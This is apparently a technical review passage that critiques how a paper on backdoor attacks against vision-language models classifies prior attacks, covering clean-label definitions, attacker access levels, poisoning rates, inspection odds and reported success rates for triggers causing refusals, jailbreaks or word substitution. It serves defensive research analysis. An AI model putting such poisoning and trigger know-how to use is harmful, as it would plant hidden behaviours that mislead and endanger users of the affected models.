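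*Sleeper Agent* is more cautious. It notes that earlier work treated changes of up to 16/255 as imperceptible, but cites a 2020 paper by Nguyen and Tran as showing that people can detect poisoned samples effectively. It gives this as its reason for testing the smaller limits, where the ASR dropped sharply. Its headline results still use 16/255.

A useful trial would copy the conditions of the attack. Inspectors would see poisoned and clean images mixed together, without the originals, and say which ones looked wrong. The researchers would report how many poisoned images the inspectors caught and how many clean ones they flagged by mistake, because an inspector who flags everything catches every poisoned image. A trial that puts each poisoned image beside its original tests how similar the two look, which is a stricter test than a dataset's user could apply without the originals.

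Even then, the result for a single image doesn't settle whether the whole attack would go unnoticed. Suppose an inspector recognises a share p of the poisoned images they see, the poisoning rate is r, and they look at k random images from a large dataset. The chance that they catch at least one is

1 − (1 − rp)ᵏ.

At a poisoning rate of r = 5%, the default in *CBV*, an inspector who looks at 200 images and recognises only one in ten poisoned images has a 63% chance of catching at least one. At r = 0.01%, which was enough to attack CLIP, an inspector who looks at 200 images and recognises every poisoned one has only a 2% chance. Slightly odd-looking poisoned images at a low rate can therefore be harder to catch than very natural ones at a high rate, so a claim that a poisoned dataset is stealthy should state the poisoning rate.

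## Deciding whether an attack is clean-label

The second column of the table in *CBV* is headed "Clean-label". For an image classifier, a poisoned photograph of a bird is clean-label if its label is still "bird". For a VLM, there are two reasonable definitions, and Shadowcast meets only one of them. If Shadowcast counts as clean-label, CBV is no longer the only attack with four ticks in the table.

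### Where the term comes from

The usual backdoor attack on a classifier takes random images, adds the trigger, and gives them all the label the attacker wants. If that label is "bird", most of the poisoned images show something else, such as a truck, cat or ship. Tsipras and colleagues, who built the label-consistent attack, showed that a defender can easily find such images. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and ran it on a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of them poisoned. The 300 images whose labels the classifier scored as least likely included about 20 poisoned images with obviously wrong labels, whereas 300 random images would include fewer than one poisoned image on average.

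The name "clean-label" comes from a slightly different kind of attack, which has no trigger. *Poison Frogs!: Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who leaves a subtly altered image on the web and waits for somebody to collect it for a dataset. The attacker wants the trained classifier to misclassify one particular image. The attacker doesn't control the labelling, and the label looks correct to an expert. These two conditions go together here because an independent person labels the image by looking at it.

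Two papers from 2019 applied the idea to backdoor attacks, and each stressed a different condition. In *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, Barni, Kallas and Tondi assumed an attacker who cannot change labels and can only alter images already in the target class. Tsipras and colleagues defined label-consistency by how poisoned samples look, requiring each one to "appear *correctly labeled* to a human".

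For a classifier, an attack that meets one condition usually meets the other, but an attacker could leave the label "bird" unchanged and alter the picture until it no longer looks like a bird. Tsipras and colleagues found that the more they altered their images, the better the attack worked and the less plausible the labels became. They therefore limited the alterations to a level at which every image they inspected still fitted its label.

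### Why a correct label makes the attack harder

A classifier learns by adjusting its weights to reduce its errors. If some pictures of trucks have the trigger and the label "bird", the trigger distinguishes them from the many trucks labelled "truck", so learning the trigger is the easiest way to reduce the error. If a picture of a bird has the trigger and the label "bird", the model can classify it correctly from the wings and beak without learning the trigger.

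Whether the poisoned images are mislabelled makes a large difference in practice. On CIFAR-10, Tsipras and colleagues needed only about 75 mislabelled images for an effective attack. When they put the trigger only on images from the target class, even 1,250 images, a quarter of the class, took the attack success rate above 50% for just one of the ten classes. Their own attack makes the real features harder to recognise so that the model learns to depend on the trigger. With 75 correctly labelled images, it passed 50% for half the classes. The model classified these images correctly during training, but its error on them stayed high when the researchers removed the trigger, which shows that it had learned to depend on it.

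Barni and colleagues kept the images easy to recognise and altered more of them. They added a faint change in brightness to handwritten digits. With "4" as the target, the ASR was 23% when they altered 20% of the 4s and 67% when they altered 30%. They contrast such shares with the 1% to 4% that is enough for an attack with wrong labels, but their own percentages are of a single class. Altering 30% of one digit changes only about 3% of the whole training set, so readers need to check what each poisoning rate is a percentage of before comparing rates.

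Altering too many images is also a problem for the attacker. The trigger should be enough to make the model predict the target class, but the model should still recognise that class without it. When Tsipras and colleagues poisoned every image in the target class, the model relied entirely on the trigger and misclassified unaltered images of that class.

### When the label is a caption

A class label comes from a short fixed list, but many different sentences can describe the same picture correctly. An attacker can therefore replace a caption and still end up with an accurate one. Whether the text is unchanged and whether it fits the image become separate questions, with four possible combinations:

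| | Text fits the altered image | Text does not fit the altered image |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker leaves the text unchanged** | The image changes only in ways the caption doesn't mention | The image changes so much that the caption is now wrong |
| **Attacker writes or edits the text** | The new caption describes the picture accurately | The new caption names something that isn't there |

An attack that gives an image a new caption that doesn't match it is dirty-label under any definition. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026), which proposes a defence for CLIP, describes an attacker who replaces captions with template sentences that name the target class, and calls this standard practice.

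An attack is clean-label on any definition if it leaves the captions unchanged and they still fit their images. According to *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, a clean-label attack on CLIP adds the trigger to images whose captions already mention the target, and doesn't change those captions. This limits how much data the attacker can poison. If 3% of the captions in a dataset mention the target, the poisoning rate can't exceed 3%.

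An unchanged caption may no longer match its image if the attack alters the image. *CBV* keeps the original captions but repaints part of each photograph, often the part that the caption describes. Guo and colleagues say that the repainted images keep their original meaning, and they show examples. The tick for CBV is therefore certain if "clean-label" means that the text is unchanged. If it means that the text matches the image, the tick depends on how representative those examples are.

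Shadowcast falls into the remaining group, with new text that fits the image.

### The dispute over Shadowcast

*Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) attacks VLMs that are being fine-tuned on images with descriptions. The attacker tries to make the model mistake Donald Trump for Joe Biden in one experiment and describe junk food as healthy in another. The attacker adds nothing to the image at the time of use, since any ordinary photograph of Trump or of a hamburger is supposed to produce the false answer. Shadowcast is therefore a borderline case in this report's terms, although *CBV* lists it as a backdoor attack.

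A poisoned pair in the first experiment consists of a photograph of Biden and a text about him. The attacker makes faint changes to the photograph so that the target model processes it much like a photograph of Trump. To produce the text, the attacker uses one model to caption the photograph and another to reword the caption so that it clearly mentions Biden. One published text describes him in a suit and tie, giving a speech from a podium.

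Xu and colleagues call this setting clean-label because the image looks harmless and matches its text. They contrast it with earlier attacks on multimodal models, where a human reviewer could notice the mismatch. This is a good argument in their scenario, because the attacker contributes new pairs to a dataset and there is no earlier text to compare them with. A reviewer sees a picture of Biden and a sentence about Biden. The attacker wrote that sentence, but this makes no difference to the reviewer because honest contributors write their own sentences too. Xu and colleagues also point out that fine-tuning data is usually of higher quality than pretraining data, which makes mismatched pairs less practical.

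Guo and colleagues classify Shadowcast as not clean-label. They define a clean-label attack as one that poisons a given dataset "while not changing any labels", and they object that Shadowcast has to modify the text and can't attack specified pairs by changing only the images. The objection is serious because a VLM learns to produce the text, so an attacker who writes it has much more influence than one who must keep the existing captions. Xu and colleagues' own reasons for rewording the captions support this. They warn that an automatic caption for a nutritious meal might list the food without calling it healthy, which could make the poisoned samples much less potent.

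Some real attackers would also have to use the existing captions. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* notes that the curator of a web-scale dataset typically keeps only links to the images. If the captions are in the curator's own files, an attacker who controls a linked website can replace a picture but not its caption. Xu and colleagues tested Shadowcast with texts written for the purpose, so their results don't show that it would work with existing captions.

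The 2018 definition requires that the labels look correct and that the attacker not control them. Shadowcast's texts meet the first condition but not the second, so both sides can cite the definition. Requiring unchanged text suits a threat in which the attacker tampers with an existing dataset, while requiring only matching text is better suited to an attacker who contributes new pairs.

*CBV*'s own scenario doesn't call for the stricter rule, because an attacker who publishes a whole dataset could write any captions they liked. If the dataset were an altered copy of a well-known one, keeping the old captions would help against users who compared the text with the original, but those users could also compare the images and find the repainted ones. *CBV* mainly criticizes earlier attacks on VLMs for using mismatched text, which makes them easy to detect, but that criticism doesn't apply to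 Shadowcast either.

The cross is still defensible, because *CBV* defines clean-label and explains why Shadowcast doesn't meet the definition. The paper's results tables are harder to defend, because they list Shadowcast under "Dirty-Label" even though its texts are new, not mismatched. The novelty claim would be fairer if it said that CBV is the only attack on VLMs in the table that leaves the text unchanged. That is narrower than calling CBV the only clean-label attack, but it doesn't depend on how clean-label is defined.

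### How to fill the cell

A tick can't express these differences. It is more informative to record who wrote the text, whether it fits the image, and who checked.

A paper's method section usually shows who wrote the text. The text may have existed before the attack, as in *CBV*, or the attacker may have written it, as in *Shadowcast*. It may also come from somebody who labels the image later, as in *Poison Frogs!*. In that case there is no original text, so it is meaningless to call the text "unchanged", but the attacker still doesn't control the label.

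Whether the text fits depends on the altered image, since that is the one in the dataset. A caption can go beyond the picture without contradicting it. One Shadowcast text lists the fruit and almonds on a platter and adds that they are rich in vitamins, fibre and protein, which is accurate but not visible in the photograph. The caption still fits, but a reviewer might become suspicious if hundreds of captions in a general dataset praised the nutritional value of the food.

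The check that each poisoned image matches its text is usually the weakest part of the evidence. Xu and colleagues recruited 11 people to rate the trained models' answers, but not the poisoned training pairs. The evidence that the pairs match is a set of published examples and the researchers' own assessment of them. An independent check would be worthwhile because captioning models make mistakes, and the rewording step could add more. It would also take little work, since there are only 200 to 300 pairs for each task.

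Applied to the attacks discussed so far, the three entries look like this:

| Attack | Who wrote the label or text | Does it fit the altered image? | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barni and colleagues | Someone else, before the attack | Yes, the change is faint | The researchers, from examples |
| Tsipras and colleagues | Someone else, before the attack | Yes, within their chosen limit | The researchers, by inspecting images |
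| Template captions for CLIP | The attacker | No | No check needed, mismatched by design |
| Shadowcast | The attacker, using two models | Yes, in the published examples | The researchers |
| CBV | Someone else, before the attack | Yes, in the published examples | The researchers |

If a comparison table can use only ticks and crosses, two columns headed "Text unchanged" and "Text matches image" would be enough to avoid the dispute. CBV would have a tick in both columns, and Shadowcast would have a tick only in the second.

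### A clean label does not mean a clean image

An attacker who can't change the labels has to put the whole attack into the image, so Tsipras and colleagues had to trade the strength of the attack against the plausibility of the labels. This constraint may also explain why Tajalli and colleagues rate the input footprint of clean-label attacks as high.

That rating covers only two attacks, Narcissus and Grond, and Narcissus accounts for most of it. Grond changes its images much less. On CIFAR-10 its PSNR is 30.7 dB, compared with 21.0 dB for Blend, an older attack that uses wrong labels. Keeping the label clean therefore often requires a large change to the image, but not always.

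*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes the reverse of a clean-label attack on classifiers: the attacker leaves every training image unmodified and changes only labels. Inspecting the images alone would not reveal the attack, but comparing them with their labels might. A table that calls an attack "clean" should therefore specify whether the term refers to the image or the label.

### Clean labels with a physical trigger

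Earlier attacks that used real objects as triggers added mislabelled photographs of those objects to the training data. For example, to make a model identify an employee in sunglasses as the chief executive, the attacker would add photographs of the employee wearing sunglasses, labelled with the executive's name. Anyone who knew either person could see that the labels were wrong.

The attack by Dao and colleagues needs neither a wrong label nor sunglasses in the training data. The attacker makes faint changes to a few photographs of the executive and leaves them labelled with the executive's name. The sunglasses appear only when the employee wears them in front of the camera, and nobody has to edit that image. The attack is clean-label whether the definition requires the label to be unchanged or to match the image, even though the trigger is in plain view when the system is in use.

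The researchers tested the attack on a face classifier and an animal classifier, with 26 to 30 poisoned images for each. They compared it with an attack that adds real photographs of the trigger object under the wrong label. The ASRs below are for the most successful version of their attack overall, when the victim retrains the whole network. Each is an average of three runs, with the standard deviation.

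| Trigger object | Wrong labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 99.5% ± 0.2 | 99.1% ± 0.7 |
| Fake beard | 100% ± 0.0 | 100% ± 0.0 |
| Tennis ball | 73.0% ± 3.9 | 75.3% ± 4.9 |
| Phone | 56.4% ± 1.8 | 61.5% ± 4.6 |

Clean-label attacks are therefore not always weaker. Dao and colleagues suggest that 30 mislabelled photographs are too few to cover all the ways a tennis ball or phone can appear, whereas the altered images in their clean-label attack teach the model more general features of the object. The small leads in the table are within or close to the variation between runs. The lead is clearer when the victim retrains only the last layer. For the phone, the best clean-label version then reached 87.7%, compared with 77.9% for wrong labels. The researchers tested only one pair of classes per object, so other pairs might give different results.

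A correct label alone didn't make the attack work. When Dao and colleagues only added correctly labelled target-class images that contained the object, the ASR was at most 0.1%.

The successful version also requires more knowledge than mislabeling images, which doesn't require a model. The attacker has to know which architecture the victim uses, because the changes are tailored to it. Images made for ResNet18, a common architecture, gave an ASR of 81.5% on a ResNet18 victim and no more than 0.4% on three other architectures. Preparing the images on all four architectures solved most of this problem, but the attacker still has to include the right ones.

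## Deciding how much control of training an attack needs

Recording the level of access an attack needs is more informative than giving it a tick or a cross for "No training manipulation", as the third column of the table in *CBV* does. The sunglasses attack would get a tick because the attacker supplies only photographs and somebody else trains the classifier, but the tick wouldn't show how much the attacker has to know about the victim's architecture. A cross could mean that the attacker adds one term to a training formula, or that the attacker builds the whole model and gives it away.

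### Five levels of attacker access

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss, a formula that scores the model's errors, so whoever chooses the loss decides what counts as an error.

| What the attacker does | Example | Realistic route |
|---|---|---|
| Adds data, knowing nothing about the model | Carlini and Terzis's attack on CLIP | Putting captioned images on websites from which others build datasets |
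| Adds data made with a part of the victim's model, or with a stand-in model | VL-Trojan | Supplying training examples to a developer who builds on a public image encoder |
| Chooses the loss or the training procedure | TrojVLM | Training a model for a client |
| Edits the weights of a trained model | DFBA | Altering a downloaded model and uploading it again |
| Releases a finished model | BadToken | Publishing a model for download or selling access to it |

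Anyone who runs the training can also poison the data, but not every level of access includes the ones below it. Someone who edits a downloaded model may have no training data and do no training. *BadToken* (Yuan, Shi and colleagues, 2025) mentions an early attack of this kind that searched for a backdoor by randomly changing a model's weights.

Releasing a model is usually the last step after malicious training or editing. It has its own row because the victim receives only the model, without the data or code behind it. The attacker also loses control at that point, since the user may train the model further. When Yuan and colleagues trained backdoored models further on 1,000 clean examples, a backdoor that added text to captions soon faded, but one that replaced a single word still had an ASR of about 90% after five passes through the examples.

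### The TrojVLM cell

*TrojVLM* (Lyu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who has "access to all the training data and training process" and uses it to change the loss. However, the table gives TrojVLM a tick, which means that the attacker doesn't manipulate training. *BackdoorVLM*, which came out about six months before *CBV*, lists TrojVLM as a training-level attack.

The tick may come from confusion over precedents. *CBV* cites both *BadNets* and TrojVLM for its own scenario, in which the attacker can only publish a dataset. The TrojVLM paper also cites *BadNets*, but for an attacker with full access. That is closer to *BadNets* itself, where the attacker supplies the trained model. However, the *BadNets* experiments relied mainly on poisoned samples, so later researchers understandably cite it for data poisoning.

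TrojVLM uses a small patch as its trigger and inserts fixed text, such as the word "banana", at a random point in the caption. A model trained on such broken sentences may start to write nonsense around the inserted text, such as "eating a spoon" in a caption Lyu and colleagues give as an example. They add a loss term, the semantic-preservation loss, meant to prevent this.

A VLM writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The usual loss for a token is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct one. Suppose the correct word is "sofa" and the model gives it a probability of 0.2. The loss is then 1.61, whether the model preferred "couch" or "spoon". The semantic-preservation loss tells these two mistakes apart. It uses embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, which tend to be similar for words with similar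 meanings. If S is the cosine similarity between the embedding that the model predicts and the correct one (1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated), the total loss is

−ln p − S.

If S were 0.9 for the model more likely to output "couch" and 0.1 for the one more likely to output "spoon", their losses would be 0.71 and 1.51, so training would penalize the nonsensical output more strongly.

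Poisoned data can't add this term, because a training example contains only an image and the text the model should produce for it. The formula that scores the model's output is in the training program, which an image or caption can't change.

The formula in the TrojVLM paper also averages the loss over the clean samples and over the poisoned samples separately, then adds the two averages, L₁ and L₂. Ordinary training with a poisoning rate of r minimises (1 − r)L₁ + rL₂, which gives every sample equal weight. If the code follows the printed formula, each poisoned sample counts (1 − r)/r times as much as a clean one, which is nine times at the paper's default rate of 10%. Someone who supplied only data would struggle to match this balance, because they would have to poison half the dataset.

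### Whether TrojVLM's data would work alone

Lyu and colleagues also trained their models without the semantic-preservation loss. The results below are for triggered images from Flickr8k, a captioning dataset. The researchers removed the inserted text before computing CIDEr, a common score for caption quality.

| Inserted text | ASR with the loss | ASR without it | CIDEr with the loss | CIDEr without it |
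|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 97.6% | 96.1% | 116.5 | 112.9 |
| Sentence | 97.9% | 97.9% | 114.3 | 108.4 |
| Web address | 98.8% | 97.4% | 115.6 | 113.3 |

The backdoor works almost as well without the extra loss, which mainly improves the rest of the caption. The results for visual question answering are similar, with ASRs of at least 96% without the loss. The tick in *CBV* is therefore defensible if it describes a reduced version of TrojVLM that uses the same poisoned data and an ordinary loss.

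But this experiment took away only one of the attacker's choices. The researchers still ran the training themselves, starting from a model they had already fine-tuned on clean data for the same task. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if a stranger downloaded the poisoned data and trained a different model on it.

*BackdoorVLM* tested a patch paired with a fixed phrase, planted through data alone. On the VLM LLaVA, the attack had an ASR of 95.5% at a poisoning rate of 5% and 0% at about 1%. This suggests that such data can work without any control of training if it makes up a large enough share of the training data. But the victim sets the final rate. Mixing a dataset that is 5% poisoned with four times as much clean data lowers the rate to 1%.

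The cell should be a cross because the row covers TrojVLM as published, which uses control of training. A fuller entry would add that the backdoor also formed without the special loss. TrojVLM would then have the same pattern as BadToken, and CBV would still be the only attack with four ticks.

### How much control of training can add

A later attack, VLOOD, gains much more from the training procedure than TrojVLM does. In *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-of-Distribution Data*, Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2024) assume that the attacker has a trained, clean model but not its training data. They continue training the model on 3,000 public image–text pairs and a poisoned copy of each pair.

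With the ordinary loss, the ASR was 99.9%, but the false activation rate was 62.7%. The researchers then added a term that penalises the model when its outputs for clean images differ from those of the original model, which runs alongside it. On its own, this term reduced both the false activation rate and the ASR to 0%. The full method adds a separate term for poisoned samples and keeps adjusting the balance between clean and poisoned data. It had an ASR of 99.9% and a false activation rate of 0%.

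The data was the same each time, so the improvement came entirely from the training procedure. A user who only downloads a dataset has no reason to run a second model as a reference or to adjust such a balance. However, half of this data was poisoned, and an attack with a lower poisoning rate might activate by mistake less often to begin with.

VLOOD also shows that access to the original data and control of training are separate, since its attacker lacks the original data but still chooses every part of the loss. Lyu's dissertation claims that TrojVLM doesn't need the original data, which conflicts with the TrojVLM paper. Even if the claim is right, it doesn't justify TrojVLM's tick.

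### BadToken, VL-Trojan and MABA

BadToken rightly has the only cross in the column. Yuan and colleagues describe the attacker as a malicious developer or service provider who has the model's architecture and weights but doesn't know what tasks or instructions users will give it. The attack replaces one word in the output, such as "dog" with "cat", or adds fixed text. Its loss has three terms, one for the backdoor, one for ordinary behaviour and one that keeps the model's image features close to those of the original model.

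When the researchers removed the loss term for ordinary behaviour, the false activation rate for the dog–cat backdoor rose from 1% to 90%. This doesn't prove that the attacker needs control of the loss, because a victim's partly poisoned dataset would contain clean examples anyway. A better test was to keep the weights of the image encoder fixed, which lowered the ASR from 98% to 26%. The encoder is the part of a VLM that turns the image into features for the language model. According to *BackdoorVLM*, fixing it is common practice, so a victim who trained in the usual way might get only a weak backdoor.

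The tick for VL-Trojan is correct but leaves out a condition. *VL-Trojan* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the attacker can alter a few training samples and has no control over the training, but knows the architecture and weights of the victim's image encoder. This knowledge matters because the victim keeps the encoder fixed, so training can't change it to detect a trigger. The attacker needs a trigger that the encoder already represents as unusual.

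Liang and colleagues found that the image trigger alone had an ASR of 99.94% when they designed it with the victim's own encoder. With three other encoders as stand-ins, the ASRs were 64.62%, 1.10% and 0.68%. Adding a text trigger to the question raised all three above 97%, but the attacker then has to control part of the question each time they want to activate the backdoor. The table has no column for this additional access. It is reasonable to assume that the attacker knows the encoder here, because every released version of OpenFlamingo, the VLM in these tests, uses the same public one.

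MABA's tick is harder to check because the threat model doesn't make clear who fine-tunes the model. *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift*, by Liang, Liang and colleagues, describes an attacker who has a pretrained VLM and builds a partly poisoned set of images, questions and answers. Fine-tuning on this set implants the backdoor. The paper calls the setting "black-box", meaning that the attacker doesn't know what data users will later give the model. Elsewhere, the term often means that the attacker can't see inside the model.

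The training objective in the MABA paper leaves the question open too. It is

λ × (total loss on clean samples) + (1 − λ) × (total loss on poisoned samples).

If λ is ½, every sample counts equally, as in ordinary training. With any other value, somebody has to change the training program. *BackdoorVLM* makes the same distinction, formally defining an attack as data-level if training applies the same loss with the same weight to clean and poisoned samples. MABA's tick is therefore correct if λ is ½ and the victim does the fine-tuning. The MABA researchers probably intended this setup, because they stress how easily attackers can manipulate fine-tuning datasets.

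### Making the poison and controlling the training

The table below puts the access needed to make the poisoned samples in its own column, separate from control over the victim's training, to make these cases easier to compare. The last two columns give the attack classifications from the two papers that include them.

| Attack | Access needed to make the poison | Control of training | Tick in *CBV*? | Class in *BackdoorVLM* |
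|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojVLM | None | Full | ✓ | Training-level |
| BadToken | The original model, which writes the captions | Full | ✗ | Training-level |
| VL-Trojan | The victim's image encoder | None | ✓ | Data-level |
| MABA | A model that finds the important parts of an image | Probably none | ✓ | Data-level |
| Shadowcast | An image encoder | None | ✓ | Data-level |
| CBV | CLIP as a stand-in | None | ✓ | Not listed |

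The two papers agree on four of the five earlier attacks and disagree only on TrojVLM. But both use a two-way division, which groups VL-Trojan with attacks that need no knowledge of the victim's model. VL-Trojan's attacker never touches the training, but does need part of the model to design the trigger. TrojVLM needs no knowledge of the model to make its poisoned samples, but its attacker has to run the training.

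CBV needs less access than VL-Trojan. Its formal objective refers to the victim's image encoder, but the attacker doesn't have it and uses CLIP instead. The results show no sign that this favours the attack on LLaVA, whose own image encoder comes from CLIP. Captioning ASR is 85.8% on LLaVA and between 83.8% and 87.7% on the other three VLMs.

The best starting point for filling in the two access columns is the threat model, which defines what the attacker may do. The next step is to look for experiments that take some of that access away, because the threat model can overstate what an attack needs, as TrojVLM's partly does. Relying only on the experiments can understate the requirements, since researchers seldom remove every advantage at once.

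### A different threat, not a weaker attack

A tick marks something an attacker would like, so a cross for training manipulation counts against an attack. This is partly fair, because more people can publish a dataset than can train a model that others will use. But how serious a threat is also depends on who the victims are. Yuan and colleagues point out that large VLMs are expensive to tune, so many people use an open model or a paid service without changing it. A poisoned dataset can harm these users only if a developer trains on it first, whereas a malicious developer can harm them directly. A company that trains its own model from a trusted starting point is much more at risk from other people's data than from their finished models.

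Of the two kinds of victim, the company can inspect its training data and change its training procedure, while the customer of a paid service can only test the model's answers.

Success rates are also not directly comparable across levels of access. An attacker who releases a model can test it first and retrain it if the backdoor is weak, but one who publishes a dataset has to accept whatever the victim's training produces. Suppose that half of all training runs on a poisoned dataset give an ASR of 99% and half give 60%. If victims trained on the dataset themselves, their models would have an average ASR of 79.5%. An attacker who trained five models on it and released the best would have a 1 − (½)⁵ = 97% chance of getting one with an ASR of 99%. That attack would look almost 20 points stronger, although the poisoned data was the same. Differences between runs can be this large in practice,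 as with the five WaNet models that differed only in their random seed.

Which of two attacks is stronger can depend on what the attacker knows about the victim's model, so a comparison needs to state this. In Liang and colleagues' VL-Trojan experiments, a plain BadNets patch, which requires no such knowledge, had an ASR of 37.30%. VL-Trojan's image trigger scored more than 60 points higher when the attacker had the victim's encoder, but it did worse than the patch with two of the three substitute encoders.

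The results in *CBV* mix levels of access in this way. For captions on LLaVA, TrojVLM has an ASR of 94.6%, BadToken 93.3% and CBV 85.8%. The table groups the attacks by whether their labels are clean and doesn't mention access. According to the main text, the earlier attacks follow the same set-up as CBV apart from two settings. If that set-up includes ordinary training, the figures for TrojVLM and BadToken are for reduced versions of those attacks. If it doesn't, those attacks had control over training that CBV didn't have. Either way, the gap of about eight points doesn't show that CBV's poisoned data is worse. To test that, the researchers would have to give every attacker the same knowledge and train every victim in the same way.

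## Deciding what kind of model an attack targets

Two attackers with the same access can get very different results if they attack different models. The last column of the table in *CBV*, "Targeting VLMs", reduces this difference to a tick or a cross. The tick covers two kinds of model that work in different ways. It also doesn't show whether the attack was designed for VLMs, whether anyone tested it on one, or whether it worked.

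### Models that match and models that write

A model that matches images to text, such as CLIP, has two encoders. One turns an image into a list of numbers, the other does the same for a text, and training adjusts both so that an image is closer to its own caption than to other captions. For image i in a batch of training pairs, let sᵢⱼ be its similarity to text j. The loss is

−ln [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ],

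where τ controls how much small differences in similarity count. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.30 to its own caption and 0.20 to the only other caption, and τ is 0.05. The fraction is then 0.88 and the loss 0.13. Training adds a matching term for each text, which compares it with all the images.

Such a model classifies a photograph by comparing it with a list of short texts, such as "a photo of a banana", and picking the closest. An attacker therefore only has to bring triggered images close to one text. *BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) poisoned 1,500 of 500,000 training pairs to do this, and CLIP then classified 99.99% of triggered images as "banana".

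LLaVA and Qwen-VL write text instead, and they have three main parts. A vision encoder turns the image into features. A connector converts these features into a form that the language model can process alongside the words of the user's instruction. The language model then writes the answer one token at a time. For an image I and an instruction x, the probability of an answer with tokens y₁ to y_T is

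p(y | x, I) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x, I).

An attacker can alter the output of a model that generates text in more ways than that of a model that chooses from a list. The trigger can change one word, add a sentence or replace the whole answer. The attacker can also put the trigger in the instruction.

Researchers disagree on whether "VLM" includes models like CLIP, which don't generate text. Lyu describes VLMs as designed for generating text from images, which excludes CLIP. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) names CLIP as an example of a VLM. All six attacks with a tick in *CBV* target models that generate text, so "Targeting text-generating VLMs" would be a more exact heading and would make clear why the table omits Carlini and Terzis's attack on CLIP.

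An attack that works on one kind of model may fail on the other. The figures for CLIP below come from Liang and colleagues, who used a poisoning rate of 0.3%. Those for LLaVA-1.5 come from *BackdoorVLM*, which used a rate of about 1%.

| Attack | CLIP chooses "banana" | LLaVA-1.5 refuses to answer |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| MABA | 33.5% | 100.0% |
| VL-Trojan | 2.7% | 100.0% |

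The two studies differ in their goals and poisoning rates as well as in the model. The MABA attack on LLaVA is a simplified version, and on that model both MABA and VL-Trojan also had a trigger in the instruction. The patch also works on LLaVA at a higher poisoning rate. The kind of model may therefore not be the only cause, but neither column of figures predicts the other well.

### Designed for, tested on, works on

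Guo and colleagues also ran five of the classifier attacks on VLMs, with little success. For these five, the cross in *CBV* reflects both the attack's design for classifiers and its poor performance in that test.

BadNets also comes from research on classifiers, but *FreqDoor* reports an ASR of 99.9% for it on BLIP-2, a VLM that writes captions. A cross for BadNets would correctly show that it wasn't designed for VLMs, but could mislead readers into thinking it doesn't work on them. Conversely, Xu and colleagues designed Shadowcast for VLMs, but it scored 0% on both models in *BackdoorVLM*, which tested it on a different goal from its original one.

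A failed attack also needs checking before it counts as evidence that a model is resistant. BadEncoder, an attack on image encoders, had an ASR of 89.0% on CLIP in the *BadCLIP++* experiments and 0% on BLIP-2 in the *FreqDoor* experiments. But the attacked BLIP-2 model could no longer caption ordinary photographs either. On one dataset, its score on BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written captions, was 0.000, while BLIP-2 models with other backdoors scored between 0.20 and 0.37. The attack had broken the model, so the test can't show whether the backdoor would work in a BLIP-2 model that still functioned normally.

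### The same attack on two VLMs

*BackdoorVLM* offers the most direct comparison between text-generating models because it runs the same attacks on two of them, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, in versions with about seven billion parameters each. Of the twelve attacks, three put the trigger in the text, five in the image and four in both. The researchers mixed about 200 poisoned samples with 20,000 clean ones and trained the connector and the language model, keeping the vision encoder fixed.

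They gave the attacks five goals, although some attacks suit only some of the goals:

- **Targeted refusal:** the model declines to answer.
- **Malicious injection:** the model answers normally and then adds a fixed sentence.
- **Jailbreak:** the model follows a harmful instruction that it should refuse.
- **Concept substitution:** the model writes "banana" where it should write "car".
- **Perceptual hijack:** the model responds as if the image were the *Mona Lisa*.

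The next table compares two of the attacks. Blended lays a faint second picture over the whole image, and the other adds one unusual word to the instruction.

| Goal | Blended, LLaVA-1.5 | Blended, Qwen2.5-VL | Word, LLaVA-1.5 | Word, Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted refusal | 97.3% | 64.3% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Malicious injection | 93.5% | 29.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Jailbreak | 95.4% | 69.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
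| Concept substitution | 70.2% | 36.3% | 73.0% | 77.5% |
| Perceptual hijack | 93.8% | 72.2% | 98.4% | 99.0% |

On LLaVA, Blended looks almost as reliable as the word trigger. On Qwen, it loses 22 to 64 percentage points, depending on the goal, while the word trigger works as well as it does on LLaVA. The benchmark gives only one figure for each case, without the variation between training runs, but a drop for all five goals is unlikely to be chance.

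The cause of the drop is harder to identify because LLaVA and Qwen have different vision encoders, language models and earlier training, and the experiment changes all of these at once. Text triggers don't always transfer either. An attack that adds a sentence to the instruction had an ASR of 53.1% for concept substitution on LLaVA and 18.2% on Qwen.

### When the text trigger does all the work

Four of the attacks in *BackdoorVLM*, including VL-Trojan and the simplified MABA, train the model on samples with one trigger in the image and another in the text. *BackdoorVLM* also tested each trigger separately. For targeted refusal and malicious injection, the text trigger had an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 98.3% on both models, while the image trigger had an ASR of 0.0%. The image trigger's ASR never exceeded 11.2% for any of the five goals.

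The image trigger contributed more when the attack's goal depended on what the picture showed. For concept substitution on LLaVA, the simplified MABA succeeded 47.7% of the time with the text trigger alone, 8.3% with the image trigger alone and 62.5% with both.

As in the dual-key attack of 2021, the models mostly relied on the text trigger. To discourage this, the researchers added training samples that had only one trigger and an ordinary answer. The results varied widely. For targeted refusal on LLaVA, VL-Trojan's success rate with the text trigger alone fell from 100% to 9.3%, while its rate with both triggers was still 98.8%. A simpler attack combining a word with a patch succeeded 79.1% of the time with the word alone and 81.7% with both, so the patch still made little difference.

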